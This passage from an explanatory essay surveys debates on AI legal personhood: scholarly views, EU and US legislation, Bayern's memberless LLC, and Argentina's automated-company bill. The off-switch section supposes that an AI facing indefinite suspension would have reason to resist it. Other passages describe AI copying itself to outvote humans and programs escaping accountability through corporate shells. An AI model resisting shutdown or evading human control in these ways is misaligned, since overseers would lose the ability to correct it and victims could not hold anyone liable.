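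He finds that liability gaps are "often overstated", and that courts can handle contracts made by software without creating new legal persons. One of his examples is a dispute over mistaken cryptocurrency trades between programs, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020 by looking at what the programmer had known. He also argues that if a central fund paid an AI's damages, the AI's legal personality would be "a mere formality".

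Like Kurki, Chesterman accepts that a penalty could deter an AI built to maximise profit, but he doubts that punishment requires personhood. Regulators can recall a dangerous product or withdraw its licence, and engineers can correct a program that breaks the law, without a trial.

He also considers whether an AI should own what it creates. In 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor, and the British, European and American patent offices rejected the applications. Patents exist largely to encourage people to invent, and an AI does not need that encouragement. Copyright can work without an AI owner too. In 2019 a Chinese court ordered a company to pay Tencent about $216 for copying a financial report written by Tencent's software.

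Chesterman's view has changed little. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026), he writes that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none has to, and that all should refrain for now. He says that personality for non-human entities "need not be plenary", but the limited option he describes for trading or logistics systems is agency *without* personhood. The AI could act for a human but never in its own name, and liability would stay with people. He would reconsider if a system ever showed sustained consciousness, empathy and accountability.

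Chesterman's case is persuasive as long as every AI has an identifiable user, owner or manufacturer. It is weaker for the ownerless systems that worry Leibo and colleagues, and Chesterman accepts that a legislature could create a new legal form if no person could be held liable under traditional rules. Showing that there is no liability gap also does not answer Salib and Goldstein, who want AI to have private rights to prevent a conflict. In 2020, Chesterman considered whether including AI in the legal system might make a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, better disposed towards us. He treated this as a thought experiment and noted that nothing guarantees the AI would reciprocate.

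### Rights that come from human nature

Ehrett also raises an objection that no insurance scheme could answer. In the American natural-rights tradition he defends, a right follows from the nature of whoever holds it. Human beings have a right to free speech because they are speaking beings by nature, and ultimately because God made them so. A government can violate such a right but cannot abolish it, and it cannot give a machine the nature that the right requires.

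American courts have moved away from this tradition by giving business corporations constitutional rights, including free speech. But Ehrett thinks New York followed the tradition when it refused to treat chimpanzees as persons, and he would apply the same reasoning about legal duties to AI. He fears that if cognitive ability became the test of personhood, people would value humans with intellectual disabilities less.

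This is a serious worry about giving AI rights on the basis of its intelligence. It has little force against a status that an AI holds for someone else's convenience, since nobody thinks less of disabled people because a supermarket chain can own property. Ehrett's historical account also leaves room for such a status. At the time of the American founding, he says, a business corporation was a creation of law with only the powers in its charter. A legislature could charter an AI in the same way without claiming that it had natural rights. Ehrett's practical objections would remain, but they concern accountability and the power of AI companies rather than human nature.

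Natural-law reasoning can also favour AI. The legal scholar Joshua Jowitt bases legal personhood on agency, so an AI that was an agent could qualify, but much depends on what agency means. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), which cites Jowitt, points out that AI researchers use the word for a system that is intelligent, can affect its surroundings and has stable goals. Philosophers in the tradition of Kant also require an agent to be capable of moral responsibility. A program that runs a warehouse for months might be an agent in the researchers' sense but not in the Kantian sense.

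### The wrong kind of consciousness

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that an AI could deserve the rights of a natural person only if it had unified conscious experience that lasted over time and could be strongly good or bad for it. They do not rule out a conscious machine, but they think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They also argue that even if today's systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind to make them persons. A human being has one continuing stream of experience, while a leading AI system increasingly works as a swarm, with no single subject to hold the rights.

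Consciousness is hard to turn into a legal test. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that scientists can measure an AI's abilities ever more precisely, but someone must still interpret whether those abilities amount to consciousness. Lawmakers might therefore have to decide an AI's legal status without knowing whether it is conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes the resulting dilemma in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023). If we give full rights to an AI that might be a person, we may sacrifice human interests for something that has no interests, but if we refuse, we may commit a terrible wrong against a person.

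Hoel and Aguirre would avoid the dilemma by building "qualiaphobic" AI, which has as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would spare lawmakers a choice they are badly placed to make. But engineers would need to know which designs produce consciousness, and scientists disagree about that.

A company's rights don't depend on consciousness, so Hoel and Aguirre need a different argument against giving AI the same kind of personhood. They predict a slippery slope. An AI in charge of a company would in practice gain the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Unlike a company, it could argue for more rights for itself. Hoel (2026) warns in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that if AI systems ever got the vote, they could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Hoel and Aguirre therefore want natural persons to control every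 AI system. They also want AI systems to be registered and to make decisions that people can read in court.

The voting example proves little about a partial status, because a legislature can let an AI hold a bank account without letting it vote. Companies have owned property for centuries and still cannot vote. But their history also gives the slippery-slope argument some support. American corporations began with the powers in their charters and later won constitutional rights in court, which an ordinary statute cannot take away. In the United States, at least, a legislature that gave AI three rights could not rule out AI gaining more later.

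### Is there anything between a company and a human being?

Some critics of partial status are sympathetic to AI rights. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) ask which status would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions. They think lawmakers can manage today's AI as property, but that this may become difficult if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which nobody can do with an object. For some future systems they prefer full legal identity, the recognition that a state gives a human being, usually by registering a birth. It would bring rights such as due process and freedom from slavery.

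Critics reject hybrid statuses because they regard the two kinds of legal person as mutually exclusive. The law creates a company and can abolish it, but it only recognises a human being, who exists whatever the law says. Apparent hybrids belong to one category or the other. When a river becomes a legal person, for example, the person is really an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river. Lawsuits against ships or casks of wine do not create hybrids either, because the objects gain no legal standing.

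This is a good argument against mixing the two *grounds* for personhood, but it doesn't show that every legal person must have the same set of rights. Schirmer's partial legal capacity, for instance, would rest entirely on the same ground as a company's personhood, since the law would create the status and could withdraw it. The Chartered Autonomous Entity that Leibo and colleagues describe is more vulnerable to the argument. It would be a product of law, like a company, but would have a right to exist indefinitely, which looks more like a human right to life.

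### Could we still switch it off?

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark have all voiced concern that a right to continue existing could prevent people from shutting down a dangerous AI. Alexander and Simon reply that company-style personhood avoids this problem because the state can dissolve the artificial persons it creates. They are right that such a person has no inviolable right to exist. But dissolving a company does not stop its software, so a statute would still have to specify who may switch off the machines.

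The harder case is an AI that the law recognises as a natural person. Alexander and Simon do not advocate building one, and they think current language models do not qualify. They expect that such an AI would have a fundamental right to continued existence. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would not, as long as somebody preserved its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and its current state, because it could later resume where it stopped.

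On this account, suspension restricts only the AI's liberty, and the law already restricts human liberty for public safety. States quarantine people with infectious diseases and detain some suspects before trial. A mandatory off-switch could work similarly, with regular reviews of whether it was safe to switch the AI back on. Alexander and Simon point out that suspension may even be gentler than detention, since a prisoner, unlike a suspended AI, experiences the lost time.

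Alexander and Simon answer the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal, but their reply is less convincing if the AI remains dangerous. A suspension that never ends is hard to tell apart from deletion, at least from the AI's point of view. An AI that expected never to be switched back on would have much the same reason to resist as one with no rights. Alexander and Simon argue that an AI with rights would be more likely to cooperate, but that depends on whether it believes someone will eventually switch it back on.

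## What have governments done, and can an AI act through a company instead?

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots (2015/2103(INL)). Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, so it asked the European Commission, which can, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots. Paragraph 59 lists options, starting with compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to pay for whatever insurance does not cover. Manufacturers and owners who contributed to a fund might get limited liability in return. Paragraph 59(f), which alarmed critics that year, suggests that the most advanced robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

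In Kurki's terms, this proposal would mainly have given robots one active incident, legal responsibility. A robot would have needed money to meet that responsibility, and the resolution left open where the money would come from.

### How Europe dropped the idea

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing the new status. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction. They also argued that no existing model of personhood fitted, because a robot modelled on a natural person would acquire human rights, and one modelled on a company would still need people to direct it. The human rights argument depends on personhood being indivisible, and under the bundle theory it can be divided. The company argument is stronger, though some lawyers doubt that a company needs people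 to direct it.

An expert group set up by the Commission also rejected electronic personhood in November 2019. It found that existing persons could be held liable for harm caused by even fully autonomous systems. An electronic person would need its own assets, and victims could recover no more than those assets, so they would soon ask courts to hold the people behind the machine liable. The group looked only at liability and took no position on whether an AI might one day sit on a company's board.

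Parliament changed course in October 2020, when a new resolution rejected legal personality for AI as unnecessary because the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. Parliament instead called for operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and pay for harm even without proof of fault, up to €2 million for death or injury. The Commission never proposed that scheme. In 2022 it proposed a weaker directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the directive.

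The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to treat software, including AI, as a product. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Even a manufacturer that was not careless must pay for injury, damage to private property and loss of private data caused by a defect. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually claim against an importer or another business in the EU. When the technology is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court can sometimes presume one.

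These rules address much of the worry about accidents without making any AI a person. They do not cover a firm that loses money on a contract, such as the seller of the unwanted machine parts. They also exempt free and open-source software that people develop outside any business, so an AI released anonymously might still leave a liability gap.

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen. The announcement did not specify any rights or duties, and there is no sign that it had any legal effect. Sophia remained a product manufactured by Hanson Robotics.

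### American laws against AI personhood

The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have passed exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems cannot be legal persons. Idaho's law forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from the general definition of "person" in its legal code. Utah forbids public bodies from granting or recognising personhood in AI or in ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. These three laws bar both natural and artificial personhood for AI, while companies remain legal persons.

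Tennessee's law seems to be narrower than the other three. The bill that legislators sent to the governor excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). A company is not a natural person either, so that wording does not rule out giving an AI a limited status like a company's. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) nevertheless counts the law as a ban on legal personhood, like the other three.

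Two much more detailed bills, Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* and Missouri's *HB 1746*, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them particular incidents of legal personhood one by one.

| | Idaho, North Dakota and Utah laws | Tennessee law, as reported | Ohio and Missouri bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status as a natural person | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Status as an artificial person | Barred | Not mentioned | Barred |
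| Owning property | No separate rule | Not mentioned | Barred |
| Liability in the AI's own name | No separate rule | Not mentioned | Barred |
| Serving as a company director or manager | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Barred |
| Marriage | No separate rule | Not mentioned | Barred |

Under both bills, the owner or user is responsible for harm that an AI causes, and the developer may be liable for defects. The bills also cover companies that put their AI in a subsidiary with almost no money. Under the Missouri bill, a court could make the parent company pay for significant harm if someone had deliberately underfunded the subsidiary to avoid paying damages. The Ohio bill has a similar rule but puts the burden of proof on the victim. Companies can therefore already serve as the liability shields that critics expect AI persons to become, and banning AI personhood does not prevent this.

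The rule on property is less clear. Ohio's bill would assign an AI's assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If one firm develops a trading agent, a second offers it as a service and a third uses it, the bill does not settle which of them owns the profits.

Neither bill had become law by September 2026. Ohio's bill will lapse if legislators do not pass it before their two-year session ends in December. Missouri's session ended in May, so supporters there would have to introduce the bill again. They had already tried a similar bill in 2025.

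### Why legislators want these bans, and why critics object

The early laws were not mainly about AI. Idaho's bill came before ChatGPT, and AI Frontiers reports that the public debate was mostly about environmentalism and animal rights. A Washington State legislator introduced a ban three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to the Snohomish River. His bill copied Utah's list of categories, which included AI.

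Sponsors who discuss AI often give religious or moral reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, appeals to the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, asked the sponsors in Idaho and Utah for their reasons. Idaho's Tammy Nichols replied that natural rights come from the Creator, not algorithms, and that AI personhood would confuse courts and contracts. Utah's sponsor had told fellow legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not".

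Kalantry objects that this reasoning would also exclude companies, which both states exempt so that they remain legal persons. She agrees that AI should not be a legal person today, but her reason is that personhood would make AI companies harder to sue. Her objection is right about the sponsors' arguments but weaker against the laws themselves. A legislator can consistently think that human beings deserve personhood, that companies are useful enough to receive it, and that AI systems meet neither test. The legislator would then need evidence that an AI person would not be useful, and appealing to the image of God does not provide it.

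A more practical motive is to keep companies accountable. The sponsor of an Oklahoma bill wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The bill passed the state's House by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

Critics mainly object that the bans are premature. AI Frontiers argues that a limited status might one day make capable AI agents easier to hold to account, and that legislators could ban specific things they fear, such as AI voting, instead of every possible status. Tony Rost, director of the organisation The Harder Problem, points out in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He suggests that the laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a major scientific assessment trigger a review.

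A later legislature can repeal the laws by an ordinary vote, so Rost goes too far when he writes that they close the question permanently. Their immediate effect is also small, because they mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons, and Banteka's count of American cases suggests that judges were unlikely to do so anyway. Even so, the sponsors would lose little by adding an expiry date, because people would stay liable until the laws expired.

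The critics have a better case against the declarations that AI is not conscious. A legislature can forbid an AI to own a bank account without deciding whether the AI is conscious, and a vote cannot settle that scientific question. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court for a different reason, arguing that it interferes with the powers of judges. The case was pending in June 2026.

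### Bayern's company without members

An AI may not need personhood of its own if it can control a company that already has it. The American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this in 2014 and developed it in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015). His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, an American business form whose owners are called members. The members set the company's internal rules in an operating agreement, which the law gives them wide freedom to write.

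Suppose that Ann owns a program that rents out computer storage. She would proceed as follows:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the program decides.
3. She transfers the program and $100,000 to the company.
4. She withdraws as a member, and nobody replaces her.

The company can now own servers, sign contracts and sue customers who don't pay. The program makes these decisions, although in law it is still only the company's property. It has no incidents of personhood itself, but it can use the company's.

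Many states have adopted a uniform LLC statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change most rules in this statute, because they are only defaults. The statute lists the exceptions, and the 90-day rule is not among them. Ann's agreement could therefore let the company continue without members.

This is a fair reading of the text, but a court might not accept it. Legislators let members change the rules so that they could arrange their own affairs, and it is odd to use that freedom to create a company with no members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued against Bayern's reading in 2018. Ann might avoid the problem by setting up two companies and making each the sole member of the other, so that neither ever lacked a member. A court would then need some other reason to dissolve them.

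### LoPucki's warning

Bayern thought such companies could be useful, but Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, thought they would be dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argues that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people because a program doesn't risk prison. A company would also give the program a legal identity, which would let it trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge.

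LoPucki doubts that governments could prevent AI from acting through companies. Algorithms can control most kinds of company in most countries, and the authorities that register companies often don't know who controls them. A company can also move its registration to another state or country quickly. Governments earn fees from registrations, so a state with strict rules would lose business to one with looser rules. Wyoming, for example, passed a law in 2021 to attract decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which make some or all of their decisions through software on a blockchain.

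Later events support his point about secrecy. A 2021 law required most American companies to report who owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. His prediction about crime is more speculative, since a criminal program could also use stolen identities or cryptocurrency, and a registered company has a bank account that a court can freeze.

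### Do the exclusion laws close this route?

The laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah probably do not stop an AI from acting through a company. They prevent an AI from being a legal person, but in Bayern's arrangement the legal person is the company. AI Frontiers also notes that the exclusion laws don't address whether non-persons can run corporations. By Kurki's test of irrevocable control, these states may therefore have left a way for an AI to gain personhood in practice despite the formal ban.

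The Ohio and Missouri bills come closer to blocking the route, because they would bar an AI from serving as a company's director or manager or in any "similar role". A court could easily find that a program that makes every decision has a similar role, even if Ann argued that she never appointed it to any position and that the company merely follows its operating agreement. Both bills would also bar an AI from controlling property, which Ann's program plainly does.

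Even then, Ann could form her company in another state and do business in Ohio. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management. A ban in one state therefore does little unless that state also refuses to deal with such companies formed elsewhere. A simpler rule would require every company to have at least one human who controls it and can be held responsible.

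### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina has been debating a similar requirement. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a bill that would create a category for businesses operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). Critics told the news agency EFE that giving legal personality to an AI was dangerous, Pessarini (2026) reports in *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*. But in the government's draft of 28 May, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades*, the company is the legal person, and the AI has no property or debts of its own.

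Under article 14 of the draft, a company of any type counts as automated if AI agents or other autonomous software run its ordinary business without human staff. It must include the word "Automatizada" in its name and pay from its own assets for harm that its AI causes. The draft still defines a company as one or more persons who contribute to a business. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, describes human shareholders as optional, which is true of the draft only in that another company can be the shareholder.

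Those shareholders normally have limited liability. Article 3 lets a court make them or the company's controllers pay if someone uses the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. A victim does not have to prove intent to defraud, but courts must apply the exception narrowly. If an automated haulage company with $50,000 in assets caused $2 million of harm, the victim would probably have to rely on this exception or prove that a particular person was at fault to recover the rest.

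Articles 258 to 265 create a separate form for DAOs, which may be wholly or partly autonomous. Here the draft requires two human roles:

- **The legal representative** must be a human being and acts for the DAO whenever a person is needed. Representatives are liable only if they cause harm intentionally, abuse their powers, or break the law, the company's rules or their instructions.
- **The promoter** sets up the DAO and has unlimited liability for the debts of forming and registering it. That liability ends once the DAO is registered and takes over those debts.

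The promoter's unlimited liability therefore protects people less than it seems to, because someone the DAO harms a year later can generally claim only against its assets. The draft does rule out Bayern's anonymous, memberless company in another way, by requiring a DAO to keep a record linking every share to an identified member.

Ministers and supporters presented the bill as a way to modernise the economy. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, told senators in June that there was no reason to think these companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). At a hearing in August, a technology entrepreneur warned that Argentina was losing founders to places with more flexible laws, such as Delaware. This is the competition for registrations that LoPucki feared. At the same hearing, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen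 objected that the bill served only to protect business owners from liability (Senado de la Nación, *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento*).

The government gave way on one point when its leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced on 19 August that automated companies would need someone responsible for them (iProfesional, *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana*, 2026). She spoke of human control but also said the management body would need at least one "persona jurídica", a term that includes companies. If the final text accepts a company in that role, the responsible person could be another firm with few assets. The new wording was not yet settled, and the bill was still in committee in late September.
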